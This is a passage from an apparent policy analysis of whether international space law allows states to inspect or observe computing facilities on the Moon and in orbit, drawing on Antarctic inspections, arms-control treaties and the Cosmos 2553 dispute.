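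Hosts at Antarctic stations have generally cooperated with inspections. The Australian Antarctic Division's *Australian Antarctic Treaty Inspections 2020* reports that four observers inspected six stations in about four weeks. A team member recalled in the agency's *Travel 10 000km across Antarctica by podcast* that no part of any station was off limits, although the visitors were "bristling with cameras". The team found the stations met the treaty's fundamental requirements.

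Even so, a right to enter at any time does not ensure that anyone will use it. Molodezhnaya, one of the six stations, was once the largest Soviet base in Antarctica. According to the agency's *Australia conducts Antarctic Treaty inspections*, nobody had inspected it on the ground since 1983, although Australia had inspected it from the air in 2010. A state could have used much of the site for another purpose for 37 years with little risk of a surprise visit.

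The Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting's *Report of the Intersessional Contact Group on Inspections in Antarctica* (2017) explains why gaps like this occur. Inspections are expensive, and many countries lack the ships and aircraft to inspect alone. Suitable experts may not have the time, and a team may not speak the language of the station's staff. Some stations were inspected often, while others had not been inspected since the treaty's environmental protocol came into force in 1998. These problems would be worse on the Moon, where one seat on a flight may cost more than an entire Antarctic inspection.

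The same report has practical lessons for Article XII. Several countries fill in a checklist about their own stations before inspectors arrive, which leaves the inspectors more time to look around. Norway warned against relying too much on these answers, because what inspectors find on the ground is more interesting. The checklists are optional, and the standard version of *Antarctic Inspection Checklists* warns inspectors not to use them as a questionnaire. One participant advised inspectors to follow a station's safety rules unless they hindered the inspection. States could adopt the same principle for the Moon without amending the treaty.

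The report also recommends teams with legal, scientific and technical skills, including people who can assess fuel tanks and sewage systems. A visit to a lunar computing centre would need someone who could identify processors and estimate their power use. Because a lander has only a few seats, that person might also have to be the pilot.

Antarctic inspections also have few consequences. The editorial describes a meeting at which nine countries, led by the United Kingdom, used the ten years of reports to propose improvements. Some parties objected that requiring a state to report on its response would infringe its sovereignty. The meeting agreed to little beyond archiving the reports so that people could search them by station. Lunar hosts would probably resist outside recommendations at least as strongly.

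The Antarctic record is good evidence that rival states can admit one another's inspectors for decades without serious trouble. The inspections were originally meant to stop the superpowers from installing missiles, and most inspectors now look for environmental damage. Both are much easier to see than the purpose of a computer program, so the record is weaker evidence that inspections could verify computing.

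### Article 15 of the Moon Agreement

Article 15 of the Moon Agreement fixes several weaknesses in Article XII. It opens facilities to all other parties expressly so that they can check compliance. It keeps the requirement of reasonable notice but drops reciprocity, so a state has the same right to visit whether or not it has a base of its own. A state with no lander could rely on another party's help or on procedures within the United Nations.

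The agreement would also help with some hard cases. Its definition of the Moon includes lunar orbits, so a party could argue that a station in one must be open to visits too. Under Article 9, a state that sets up a station must immediately inform the UN Secretary-General of its location and purposes, so visitors would know where to go. If consultations fail to settle a dispute, either side may ask for the Secretary-General's help without the other's consent.

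Some American critics objected in 1979 that the agreement would expand foreign governments' right to inspect US facilities. On Goldberg's reading, dropping the word "reciprocity" should have changed very little. The critics evidently thought the word gave the United States some protection, which suggests that his reading had not persuaded everyone, even among Americans.

These improvements apply only among the agreement's few parties. If Australia built a station, the Netherlands could visit it under Article 15. Either country would have to rely on Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty to visit an American, Chinese or Russian station.

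### Planned bases and safety zones

The first real test of Article XII could come in the 2030s. A US executive order of December 2025 set the goals of returning Americans to the Moon by 2028 and placing the first elements of a permanent outpost there by 2030. China aims to land astronauts by 2030. China and Russia lead the International Lunar Research Station project and have announced plans for a basic version of the station near the south pole by about 2035. Lunar programmes often run late, so these target dates are not reliable forecasts.

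Both groups are interested in the region around the south pole, where some permanently shadowed crater floors may hold ice. Their bases could be close enough for crews to visit each other by rover. Reciprocity would then have some practical force, because each side would have a base to show and could lose access to the other's if it refused visits.

The United States and its partners have proposed to manage such closeness with safety zones, which appear in the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles that the United States and seven other countries first signed in 2020. A safety zone is an area in which one state's operations could reasonably be expected to interfere harmfully with another's. The state announces the zone, explains it, and coordinates with others who want to enter. The zone should be no larger than the activity justifies and should end when the activity does. Signatories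 also promise to respect free access to all areas of celestial bodies.

A safety zone adds little to the rules for visiting the inside of a station, because Article XII already requires notice and consultations. It could matter more outside, where Article I provides for free access without mentioning notice. A state that wanted to drive a rover past a computing centre's radiators might have to coordinate first, and the host could try to treat that as a requirement to get its permission. The Artemis Accords do not authorise this, and they do not bind China or Russia, which have not signed them. But a large zone around a sensitive facility could discourage visitors even if it had no legal force.

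Safety zones could also help verification, because a state that announces one reveals that it has something there. Participants in a discussion summarised in Moon Dialogs' *Registering Lunar Activities* (2021) noted that the accords' signatories have committed to make the nature and location of their operations public. If a state kept this commitment, other governments would at least know which sites to ask about.

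States are discussing some of these questions in the Action Team on Lunar Activities Consultation, which COPUOS set up in 2024. In April 2026, ten states urged the team to discuss an international consultation mechanism and to test the idea in tabletop simulations, according to The Space Review. Others preferred a framework focused on definitions and exchanging information. In June, the members agreed only to keep discussing whether to establish a mechanism. UNOOSA gives 2027 or 2028 as the date for the team's final report.

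Delegates have returned to the old argument about reciprocity in these talks. They spent considerable time on the difference between "sharing" information, which a state can do alone, and "exchanging" it, which some thought implied getting something back. The team's co-chairs have identified five possible functions for a mechanism, including sharing information before missions and managing harmful interference, but not visits to facilities. The team could still agree on useful details such as a normal notice period, a list of acceptable safety objections, and a deadline for offering another date. These would be easier to settle now, before any state has a base to protect.

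## Why satellites in orbit cannot be inspected by right

A computer on the Moon is open to visits under Article XII, but the same computer in orbit is not. No sentence in the Outer Space Treaty forbids states to inspect one another's satellites. The prohibition follows from three features of the text:

- Article XII covers only facilities on a celestial body.
- Article VIII leaves jurisdiction and control over a satellite with its state of registry.
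- No other article gives one state access to another's satellite.

A state that wants to board, dock with or open a foreign satellite therefore needs the consent of the state of registry.

### What the treaty leaves out

The access provision in Article XII probably covers only celestial bodies because it came from the US draft of the treaty. According to the US State Department's history of the treaty, that draft, from June 1966, dealt only with celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft covered all of outer space. The United States accepted the wider scope, but the negotiators never extended Article XII to orbit.

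The treaty therefore bans nuclear weapons in orbit without giving anyone a right to look for them. At a May 2026 meeting of officials and experts, one participant called it "an arms control treaty without a verification regime", according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* (2026). The parties did not agree to inspections for nuclear weapons in orbit, so it is hard to read a right to inspect computers there into the same text.

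The United States had accepted a similar gap before. In October 1963 the General Assembly called on states to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space. The resolution had no provisions for verification. The United States supported it anyway because US officials thought their tracking systems could detect launches and devices in orbit, although a government can detect a satellite without knowing what is inside it.

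Article VIII applies both in orbit and on celestial bodies, so a state keeps jurisdiction over its lunar station as well as its satellites. Article XII requires the state to admit visitors to the station despite that jurisdiction, but nothing requires it to admit them to a satellite in orbit. Article VIII does not expressly exclude other states from inspecting a satellite, but one state's authority over it would mean little if any other government could open it. Article VIII also provides that going into space does not affect who owns an object.

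The law is less clear for an unregistered satellite, because no state has jurisdiction over it under Article VIII. On the high seas, a warship may board a ship without nationality, but space law has no such rule, and the satellite still belongs to somebody. A government that opened an unregistered satellite would have a better legal argument than if it opened a registered one, but the argument could still fail. The owner's government might not protest, because it would have to admit that the satellite existed.

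Article VIII does contain one small duty to disclose. A country that finds another state's space object on its territory must return it, but the state of registry must first supply identifying data if asked. The article does not settle whether the finder may examine the object before returning it, and little of a computing satellite would normally survive re-entry anyway.

Some inspections could realistically be done by consent. In February 2020 a commercial servicing vehicle docked with the communications satellite Intelsat 901 to take over its steering, under a contract with the satellite's owner. Governments could let inspectors approach or dock on similar terms without amending any treaty, but they would be much less likely to do so for a satellite they were trying to hide.

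### Consultation under Article IX

Article IX lets a state request consultations about another state's plans and requires states to act with "due regard" to one another's interests. A state must also consult others before starting an activity that it has reason to believe could interfere harmfully with their peaceful activities.

Listner, in an article published by the US Air Force's Air University, traces these duties to Project West Ford, an Air Force plan to create an artificial ionosphere by scattering copper fibres in low Earth orbit. Article IX grew out of scientists' concern to preserve space for research, which helps explain why it deals with disturbance and not secrecy.

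Article IX is a weak basis for inspection. It covers activities that another state has planned, so it applies poorly to a satellite already in operation. Even an inspector who can point to potential interference may only request a consultation. The article sets no deadline for a reply and does not oblige the other state to let anyone inspect its satellite.

Lee, in *Creating Enforcement Mechanisms for the 1976 Registration Convention* (2009), argues that Article IX nevertheless implies a duty of transparency, because a state cannot show due regard for activities it knows nothing about or judge whether a hidden activity will interfere with its own. Lee also cites Article I, which requires states to use space for the benefit of all countries, and reasons that if states act on everyone's behalf, everyone should be entitled to know what they are doing.

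The argument from Article IX is fairly persuasive for facts that bear on interference, such as a satellite's orbit and radio frequencies. It is harder to extend to what the processors are computing, because other operators don't need to know that to avoid the satellite. The argument from Article I is weaker. Lee also quotes the lawyer Bin Cheng, who concluded from the drafting history that the passage on benefits declared a principle and created no specific legal rights. Even if Lee is right on both points, states would owe one another information about their satellites, not access to them.

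Article IX may restrict inspectors more than it helps them. A government planning to fly close to a foreign satellite must consider whether the approach could cause harmful interference and, if so, consult first. Listner suggests that states may have created an exception for national security through their practice. Such an exception would free both military inspectors and the operators of secret satellites from the duty to consult.

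### Observation under Article X

Article X requires parties to consider, "on a basis of equality", requests from other states for an opportunity to observe the flight of space objects "launched by those States".

The words "those States" in Article X most naturally refer to the states making the request. On that reading, the article lets a launching state ask for help in following its own satellites from another country's territory, for example from a tracking station there, but doesn't help it inspect someone else's satellite. The history fits this reading, since a dispute over tracking stations was among the last that the negotiators settled in 1966.

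Even if Article X did cover the host's own launches, the host would only have to consider the request and could then refuse it. Any observation would require the two states to agree on its nature and conditions. If the host agreed, the visitors could watch the launch, which would tell them very little about the computers on board.

### Approaching a satellite without touching it

The treaty does not expressly prohibit a state from flying one satellite close to another. *Constant Vigilance?* (Azcárate Ortega, Cesari and Revill, 2023), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, distinguishes cooperative inspection in orbit from non-cooperative inspection, in which the operator has not agreed. A non-cooperative inspector can photograph a satellite from nearby, follow it for months, or measure its emissions.

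*Transparency and Confidence Building Measures for Outer Space Activities* (Martinez, 2023) lists a promise to avoid close approaches without consent among possible future commitments. States would have little need for such a promise if existing law already banned these approaches. The general freedom to use outer space therefore covers close approaches, subject to due regard and the duty to consult about harmful interference.

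Neither "due regard" nor "harmful interference" has an agreed definition, so the limits they set are uncertain. The table gives the most likely legal position for several acts.

| Act by the inspecting state | Likely legal position without consent |
|---|---|
| Photographing a satellite from a nearby orbit | Lawful, with due regard for safety |
| Measuring heat or radiation that it gives off | Lawful on the same terms |
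| Following it so closely that it has to move away | Doubtful, since the operator loses fuel and working time |
| Passing X-rays through it | Doubtful, and probably requires consultation first |
| Blocking its sunlight or laser links | Harmful interference if it disrupts the satellite's work |
| Docking with it or opening a panel | Unlawful |

The rows about fuel and laser links matter especially for computing. Satellites in an orbital data centre may depend on lasers to pass work to one another, and an inspecting satellite that drifted into a beam could interrupt a job running on many machines. The operator would then have a much stronger complaint than if the inspecting satellite had only taken photographs.

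Safety is another reason to announce an approach. Azcárate Ortega and colleagues recount that in 2019 the European Space Agency's satellite Aeolus nearly collided with a Starlink satellite after the operators missed each other's communications, even though neither operator was attempting an approach. If an inspecting satellite hit its target, Article VII could make the state that launched the inspecting satellite liable for the damage.

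Governments have objected to close approaches without establishing that they are illegal. In September 2018 France's defence minister, Florence Parly, said that in 2017 the Russian satellite Luch-Olymp had come close to Athena-Fidus, a French-Italian military communications satellite. She accused Russia of trying to intercept Athena-Fidus's signals and called this espionage. The charge may be politically serious, but the Outer Space Treaty does not prohibit espionage.

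In January 2020 the Russian satellite Cosmos 2542 adjusted its orbit to keep pace with USA 245, a US reconnaissance satellite. General John Raymond, the head of the US Space Force, said that Russian satellites had come within about 160 km of it and called their behaviour "unusual and disturbing". Satellites pass much closer to one another every day, so distance alone can't have been the objection. The United States flies inspection satellites near geostationary orbit, so it has little reason to argue that every uninvited approach is unlawful.

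The legal limits also affect which instruments an inspector can use. Participants in the GCSP meeting thought X-raying a satellite to look for a nuclear weapon suited cooperative inspections, because it would take two inspecting satellites exactly aligned with the target. Several experts noted that a single satellite with a gamma-ray detector could look for a weapon without the operator's help, because the detector only receives radiation. Processors emit nothing comparable that would identify the program they are running. Passive detection, the most lawful kind of close inspection, is therefore considerably less useful for computing than for warheads.

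Uninvited inspection also risks escalation, since the operator may not be able to tell an inspecting spacecraft from a weapon. Some participants thought that announcing the inspection or conducting it jointly with other states could reduce this risk. But an announcement, like notice of a visit on the Moon, would give the operator time to prepare.

### The proposals of 1957 and 1988

Governments have tried several times to create the right of inspection that the treaty lacks. Most of these proposals focused on rockets and launch sites, where inspectors can examine an object before it is launched out of reach.

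In early 1957, before anyone had launched a satellite, the United States proposed international verification of tests of space objects. Project Ploughshares (2022), a Canadian peace research institute, describes the US plan as oversight and inspection of missile development. In August the Western powers included an inspection system for outer space in a wider proposal for partial disarmament. Inspectors would have checked that rocket tests were for peaceful purposes.

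The Soviet Union refused inspection. It was then testing its first intercontinental missile and preparing to launch Sputnik, and inspectors would have seen its most important military programme just as it was about to take the lead. It made its own proposal for UN control of space and a ban on military uses. Between 1960 and 1962 it insisted on linking limits in space to the removal of US missile bases abroad, which the Western powers rejected.

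By 1988 the Soviet Union was proposing an International Space Inspectorate, which would have stationed inspectors at launch sites to examine objects before launch and confirm that they were not weapons. This went far beyond anything in the Outer Space Treaty. Because the inspectors would have examined satellites on the ground, in the launching state's territory, they would not have needed to find or approach them in orbit.

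The proposal went to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva that works by consensus. The forum made little progress, according to *The History of PAROS* (Reitmann, 2025), a history of efforts to prevent an arms race in space. Its committee on space, which met from 1985 to 1994, began with general discussion because members could not agree to negotiate a treaty. Some Western governments denied that there was an arms race in space and considered existing law sufficient. States therefore never agreed on the ban that the inspectorate was supposed to verify.

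Military interests also help explain the change in the Soviet position. In 1957 inspection threatened a Soviet missile programme, but in the 1980s Soviet leaders were more worried about US plans for missile defences in space, which inspectors at American launch sites might have exposed. A state's support for inspection in principle therefore does not reliably predict whether it would admit inspectors to its most valuable projects, which could easily come to include advanced computing.

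### The Russian-Chinese draft treaty

Russia and China submitted a draft treaty in 2008 and a revised version in 2014. The parties would have promised not to place weapons in space and not to use or threaten force against space objects. Unlike the Soviet plan of 1988, the draft created no inspectorate and no right of inspection. Reitmann quotes a clause that left the checking of compliance to a possible later protocol.

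Several countries, including the United States, were unwilling to accept the obligations first and negotiate verification later. US-Soviet arms control treaties had generally settled the two together. If verification is left until after a treaty is in force, a state that dislikes inspection can prolong the talks indefinitely while still benefiting from the other side's promises.

Critics also doubted that anyone could verify whether a satellite met the draft's definition of a weapon. A robotic arm built to remove debris could also damage a working satellite, and almost any satellite could ram another. An inspector might examine the hardware correctly and still not know how its owner meant to use it, and the same is true of processors.

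Another objection was that the draft did not prohibit states from having ground-based missiles that can destroy satellites. Russia and China replied that the ban on force would cover the use of such missiles. This was a reasonable answer about attacks, but states would still be allowed to have the missiles. The draft remains under discussion, and disagreements over its effectiveness and verification continue.

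### Voluntary visits to launch sites

In 2013 a UN-mandated group of experts from 15 countries agreed on a more modest measure. They recommended that states invite one another to visit launch sites and control centres and see demonstrations there. Martinez notes that the General Assembly adopted their report without a vote.

These visits are voluntary, so the host decides whom to invite and what to show them. Visitors might see a launch pad and a control room without coming near a satellite. A visit can build trust between officials, but visitors have no right to see a building that the host leaves off the tour. Martinez writes that voluntary measures in general complement the verification of binding agreements but do not replace it.

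According to Reitmann, states have done little to carry out the 2013 recommendations, which include visits. The UN Disarmament Commission largely repeated the recommendations in 2023, again by consensus.

A binding scheme could go much further. Azcárate Ortega and colleagues point to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, a US-Soviet missile agreement no longer in force, which let inspectors measure the outside of a vehicle and use sensors to image the inside. The UNIDIR study suggests that inspectors might follow a spacecraft from near the factory, through assembly and testing, to the launch.

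Companies would probably resist, because inspectors could learn commercial secrets. The number of facilities is also growing, so inspections could become expensive unless states agreed on a yearly quota. Even under the US-Soviet treaties, inspectors could not wander around a declared site looking for forbidden items. Azcárate Ortega and colleagues therefore regard on-site inspection as a last step, after states have tried less intrusive methods.

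### The UN talks of 2025 and 2026

The main UN talks on space security now take place in a working group open to all member states. The General Assembly created it in December 2024 by merging two groups, one on voluntary norms and one on measures that could lead to a treaty. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists two five-day sessions a year from 2025 to 2028, when the group is due to make recommendations.

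Progress has been slow. *Open in Name Only* (West, 2025) says the first session, in April 2025, was meant to be "a turning point in space diplomacy", but delegates could not agree on an agenda, partly because Russia wanted it to focus solely on a binding treaty. In July 2025 they settled on separate tracks for binding and voluntary measures. More than 50 states spoke at that session, according to the Secure World Foundation.

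The group inherited some ideas about verification from earlier groups of experts. Experts in a UN group in 2018 and 2019 broadly agreed that any space security measure must be effectively verifiable, but they adopted no report. Another group, of 24 experts, adopted a report in 2024 that listed verification and dispute settlement among the possible elements of a treaty. WFUNA (2025), a study guide from the World Federation of United Nations Associations, reproduces the 24 experts' conclusion that their report could serve as a "reference document" for negotiations. However, the experts did not all endorse every element, and a reference document does not oblige any government to accept inspectors.

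The 2024 report also suggested that states keep an adequate distance from one another's satellites and notify operators of close approaches. Such a rule would make accidents and misunderstandings less likely. It could also make verification harder, because an inspecting satellite needs more time to gather the same evidence from farther away. States could keep inspection possible by permitting announced approaches for that purpose and setting a minimum distance for all others.

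The agenda of the third session in July 2026 included close approaches, destructive activities, self-restraint and the protection of civilian services, according to VCDNP's *Concrete Measures and Language on Addressing Space Threats* (Reitmann, 2026). The Philippines reaffirmed the obligation of due regard, its space agency reported (PhilSA, 2026). Canada and Pakistan presented working papers at a side event, which Reitmann (2026) describes as helping to move the talks from general reflection towards possible outcomes. By December, however, the trade publication Breaking Defense judged that the second year of talks had yielded very little, according to Newsroom America's *UN Space Arms Talks Stall as Military Space Race Accelerates* (2026).

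These topics mostly concern behaviour that others can see. Many diplomats prefer to regulate behaviour because, as Martinez argues, a satellite's capabilities are very hard to judge from a distance, while many observers can watch its movements. This approach is sensible for threatening manoeuvres but much less suitable for computing, because a satellite can run any program without changing its orbit.

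Most participants in the May 2026 meeting in Geneva doubted that states would negotiate a formal verification protocol to the Outer Space Treaty. They saw more promise in customary law, which could develop as states declared what they were doing, shared information and inspected satellites in ways that others accepted. Customary law might gradually come to permit uninvited approaches if governments stopped protesting against them. A customary right to dock with or open another state's satellite is much further off, because states do not claim such a right.

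## National technical means

A state with no right to open another state's satellite can still observe it from outside. Arms-control treaties made this kind of observation an accepted method of verification half a century ago and gave it legal protection, but the space treaties did neither.

### The agreements of 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote national technical means into two agreements that they signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, restricted defences against long-range missiles. The SALT I Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years. Article XII of the ABM Treaty contains three undertakings:

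- Each party will use its national technical means in accordance with "generally recognized principles of international law".
- Neither party will interfere with the other's means when the other uses them in that way.
- Neither party will use "deliberate concealment measures" that impede verification by these means.

Article V of the SALT I agreement, reproduced in Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021), has the same three clauses. The physicists Garwin and Sagdeev credit the ABM Treaty with setting the precedent for accepting national technical means and banning interference with them.

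Neither agreement defines the term. Both governments treated their reconnaissance satellites as secret, and the United States did not publicly acknowledge its own until 1978. *New START ABA*, a later US government analysis, describes national technical means as systems, such as reconnaissance satellites, that collect information useful for verifying compliance. The reference to international law rules out methods such as flying a spy plane through the other side's airspace. Satellites avoid that problem because no state has sovereignty over orbit.

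The ban on concealment covers only deliberate measures and does not require either side to change its current construction or assembly practices, so a shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could keep the roof. This evidently worried the US delegation, which made a formal statement stressing that Article V mattered for the fitting out and berthing of submarines. Similar wording in a computing agreement would do little to expose how a satellite was built, because manufacturers have always assembled satellites indoors.

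The negotiators also chose limits that each side could check with cameras in orbit. The SALT I agreement limits the number of launchers, mostly silos and submarine tubes, but not the number of warheads. It also bars significant increases in silo size, which the two delegations took to mean increases of more than 10 to 15%. By the same logic, an agreement on orbital computing that relied on national technical means would have to limit something visible, such as the number of satellites or the area of their solar panels, rather than the number of calculations they perform.

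### Later treaties and the end of New START

The United States and Russia have continued to collect most of their evidence by national technical means, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, but since the 1980s their treaties have added data exchanges and inspections. Some later provisions also made weapons easier to see from above. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, one side could ask the other to open the roofs of certain missile shelters and display the missiles within six hours. The START treaty of 1991 largely banned the encryption of radio data from missile tests.

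New START, which entered into force in 2011, continued this approach. Nuclear and non-nuclear bombers of the same type had to look different, either to national technical means or to inspectors. Each side gave 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory, which helped the other side's satellites follow it.

States could adapt these ideas to computing. An agreement might require data-centre satellites to have a distinctive exterior, or to idle their processors for an hour on request while other states measured how much the satellites cooled. The cooling would indicate how much power the processors had been using, though not what they had been using it for.

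Article X of the *New START Treaty* repeated the bans on interference and concealment, but without the word "deliberate". It expressly prohibited concealment at test ranges but allowed environmental shelters for weapons and covers at missile bases, because banning these would have disrupted normal operations, according to the US analysis. The analysis also gives examples of interference, stating that a party may not "destroy, blind, jam" the other's systems.

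New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia with no legally binding limits on deploying strategic weapons (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, 2026). Russia had offered to observe the treaty's central limits for another year, but without verification (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*). President Trump did not take up the offer, and his administration wants talks that include China (Arms Control Association, *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, 2026).

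The ban on interference and about 2,000 notifications a year ended with the New START treaty, according to the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty*. Verification had already weakened. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* notes that the two sides used to make 18 inspection visits a year, but President Putin halted access in 2023.

| Treaty | Rule on concealment | Extra help for observers | End |
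|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | No deliberate concealment | A joint commission to discuss problems, including accidental interference | US withdrawal, June 2002 |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | No deliberate concealment | Use of the same commission | Five-year term |
| INF Treaty | No concealment | Shelter roofs opened on request | US withdrawal, August 2019 |
| New START | No concealment, with exceptions at bases | Notices, and test data from up to five launches a year | Expired February 2026 |

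### No protection in the space treaties

None of the five UN space treaties mentions national technical means. A state may watch foreign satellites, but a satellite's owner has no duty to leave it observable. The owner could coat the satellite in dark material, release decoys beside it, and change its orbit while others cannot see it without breaching any of these treaties, provided the owner registered the satellite and showed due regard for others.

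General international law gives the observing state some protection. Destroying its satellite could violate the UN Charter's ban on the use of force, and jamming its radio links could breach the International Telecommunication Union's rules on harmful interference. Dazzling a camera with a laser for a few seconds is harder to classify. The ABM Treaty and New START avoided such questions between their parties by prohibiting any interference with a protected system.

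That protection applied only between two countries, and only to systems verifying the treaty in question. It may have had a wider effect in practice, since a satellite that photographed missile silos could also photograph unrelated sites. Still, none of these treaties would have protected a satellite from Chinese interference while it checked on China's data centres in orbit. A computing agreement would need its own clauses on interference and concealment, with an exception for ordinary engineering, because satellites carry insulation and shielding that incidentally hide what is inside.

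### Help with identification under Article VI

Space law mentions tracking equipment in one provision, Article VI of the Registration Convention, which calls on states that have it to help those that do not. Jakhu and colleagues explain that the negotiators understood many governments would be unable to identify a dangerous object themselves.

The duty arises only if the requesting state is a party to the Convention and the Convention's other provisions have failed to identify the object, so a government has to try the UN Register first. The object must also have damaged the state or its people or companies, or be one that, in the Convention's words, "may be of a hazardous or deleterious nature". The requesting state must describe the time, nature and circumstances of the events as fully as it can. It may send the request directly or through the UN Secretary-General.

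Other parties, particularly those with monitoring and tracking facilities, must respond "to the greatest extent feasible". However, they are only required to help on "equitable and reasonable conditions", and the states concerned must agree on the arrangements. A country with good radars could therefore ask for payment, withhold whatever would reveal how well the radars work, or delay the negotiations. The Convention has no procedure for deciding whether that country has done enough.

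To use Article VI to ask about a suspected data centre, a government would have to show that the satellite might be dangerous. An unregistered satellite that repeatedly passed close to others would probably qualify, but one that merely trained AI models would not, unless states read "deleterious" much more broadly than the damage-related context suggests. Even a successful request would obtain only the object's identity, though this could still be valuable because other governments would know which state to question. However, the state with the best radars in the region, and so the best able to help identify the satellite, might be the one hiding it.

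### What observers can establish

States track objects with radars and telescopes on the ground and with cameras in orbit. Jakhu and colleagues cite systems that can detect an object 75 cm across up to 30,000 km away, or one of about 10 cm at around 1,900 km. A large computing satellite would be well within these limits. But most sensors in the US network that Jakhu and colleagues describe are in the Northern Hemisphere, so a satellite could manoeuvre over the Southern Hemisphere without anyone noticing until later.

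The size of a satellite's solar panels gives a rough idea of its power. Sunlight near Earth delivers about 1.36 kilowatts per square metre. If the panels convert a quarter of that into electricity, each square metre yields about 340 watts. A satellite with 100 kilowatts for computing, which SpaceX projects per tonne of satellite, would need around 290 square metres of panels, slightly more than the area of a tennis court. An observer who could measure the panels would have an upper limit on the satellite's continuous power supply.

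Heat provides a separate check, because processors turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which the satellite has to radiate away as infrared light. A communications or radar satellite may use just as much power, but it sends some of it out as radio waves. A large, warm satellite that transmits very little by radio would be a reasonable candidate for a data centre, though it might also be a radar satellite in standby or a relay that uses lasers.

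| Question | Evidence available from outside | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Does the satellite exist? | Radar and telescopes | High for large satellites |
| What is its orbit, and does it manoeuvre? | Repeated tracking | High, sometimes after a delay |
| What are its size and shape? | Images from nearby satellites, radar | Good if the images are sharp |
| Does it transmit by radio? | Receivers | Good, though encryption hides the content |
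| How much power could it use? | Panel area and warmth | Rough estimate |
| What do its processors compute? | None | None |
| Who are its customers? | None | None |

The last two rows matter most for an agreement on the use of computing, and a better camera would not help with either. An agreement that limited total computing capacity would be easier to check, although observers would still have to guess how efficient the processors were.

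Finding an undeclared satellite requires recognising it as well as detecting it. The *COSMOS 2553* page of the public website N2YO gave a total of 35,774 tracked objects on 18 November 2026. Observers would probably already have an undeclared data centre in their catalogue, under a number and perhaps a misleading label, but would have had no reason to look at it closely.

### Commercial images of satellites

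Private companies can now take detailed images of satellites in orbit. After a Starlink satellite suffered an anomaly on 17 December 2025, the imaging company Vantor (2025), working with SpaceX, photographed it the next day using its WorldView-3 satellite. The image, taken from 241 km away at a resolution of 12 cm, showed that the Starlink satellite was mostly intact. *Doomed SpaceX Starlink satellite photographed from orbit* (2025) reports that other data suggested the satellite had released a small number of fragments.

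Outsiders could check part of Vantor's account. The company placed the encounter over Alaska, but the newsletter spacedomain (2026), in *Starlink's First Space Debris Event*, found a position near the South Pole more likely. The disagreement does not affect what the picture shows, but it illustrates why a verifier should want the time and viewing geometry along with an image, so that others can compare them with the known orbits.

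SpaceX wanted this picture, so the case proves little about satellites whose owners would rather avoid attention. Vantor's June 2025 image of ShiJian-26, a Chinese remote sensing satellite, is more relevant and has a resolution of 1.9 cm. A satellite body 3 metres wide would span 25 pixels at the Starlink image's resolution. At 1.9 cm it would span about 158, which is enough to measure panels and radiators and to recognise many antennas. Vantor also photographed NISAR, a US-Indian radar satellite, after it had opened its large reflector, which confirmed the deployment independently of the satellite's own data.

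Commercial images are useful legally and politically because a government can publish them without exposing its own spy satellites. Countries without such satellites can also buy them. But the companies are not fully independent of governments. According to the newsletter, US companies have recently produced more images of other spacecraft because of deregulation, which Washington could reverse. In an October press release, Vantor (2025) announced a US Space Force contract to track objects through "blind spots" in existing coverage. Russia or China might reasonably ask whether a company with such a customer would publish images that embarrassed the United States. Buying from companies in several countries would partly answer this objection.

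### The case of Cosmos 2553

The dispute over the Russian satellite Cosmos 2553 shows how much observation can establish when governments disagree about a satellite's purpose. Russia launched it from Plesetsk on 5 February 2022. According to *Cosmos-2553* (2022), the defence ministry described it as a "technological spacecraft" carrying new instruments for testing under radiation and heavy charged particles. The same article reports that outside analysts commonly saw it instead as the first of a series of radar satellites called Neitron.

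Russia submitted its registration data for February 2022 fairly promptly, on 16 March, less than six weeks after the launch, according to the United Nations index. But Russia's entries for military satellites usually name only the defence ministry as the customer. The entry for Cosmos-2589 in the United Nations' *Registration data on space objects launched by the Russian Federation* (2025) is an example. Such a description would fit a radiation experiment, a radar satellite or a test of weapon components equally well.

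The orbit of Cosmos 2553 is known. N2YO's tracking data for 18 November 2026 show it circling Earth 11.328 times a day, or once every 127.1 minutes. By Kepler's third law, its average height is about 1,996 km, which agrees with the figure of about 2,000 km reported at launch. By that date, the satellite had completed nearly 20,000 orbits. Anyone can confirm these facts with a calculator, without trusting the Russian or US government.

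The US allegation became public in February 2024. After the chair of the House Intelligence Committee warned of a serious threat, the White House confirmed that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon but had not deployed it. Officials told reporters that the weapon was nuclear. A nuclear weapon could disable many satellites at once. President Putin denied that Russia intended to put nuclear weapons in space.

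In May 2024 Mallory Stewart, the US assistant secretary of state responsible for arms control, made an argument that outsiders could assess. She said Russia had a satellite in a region that no other spacecraft used. Radiation there, she said, was stronger than in ordinary low orbits but too weak for the accelerated testing of electronics that Russia had given as the satellite's purpose. Press reports identified the satellite as Cosmos 2553. US officials claimed only that it was helping Russia to develop a nuclear weapon, not that it carried one.

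Stewart's argument casts doubt on Russia's explanation but does much less to support the American one. If Cosmos 2553 was not there mainly to test electronics, it could still have been a radar satellite or had several purposes. US government sources also did not all describe it the same way. A copy of the encyclopedia article *Kosmos 2553* quotes NASA's archive, as of May 2024, as calling it a military reconnaissance satellite, possibly a radar one. That entry may have been out of date, or its compilers may not have had access to the secret evidence.

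Private trackers later reported on the satellite's condition. The US company LeoLabs concluded from radar data and another company's images that it was tumbling. Slingshot Aerospace had seen the satellite's brightness vary in 2024, which also suggested a tumble, but later observations by Slingshot indicated that the satellite had steadied. Tumbling would be a sign that the satellite had failed, but would not show what it had been doing before.

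The United States kept secret the evidence for its main claim, including how it had learned of the weapon programme, which components Cosmos 2553 was supposed to be testing, and what connected the satellite to the programme. Other governments therefore could not verify the allegation, although they could verify other facts about the satellite.

### The Security Council votes

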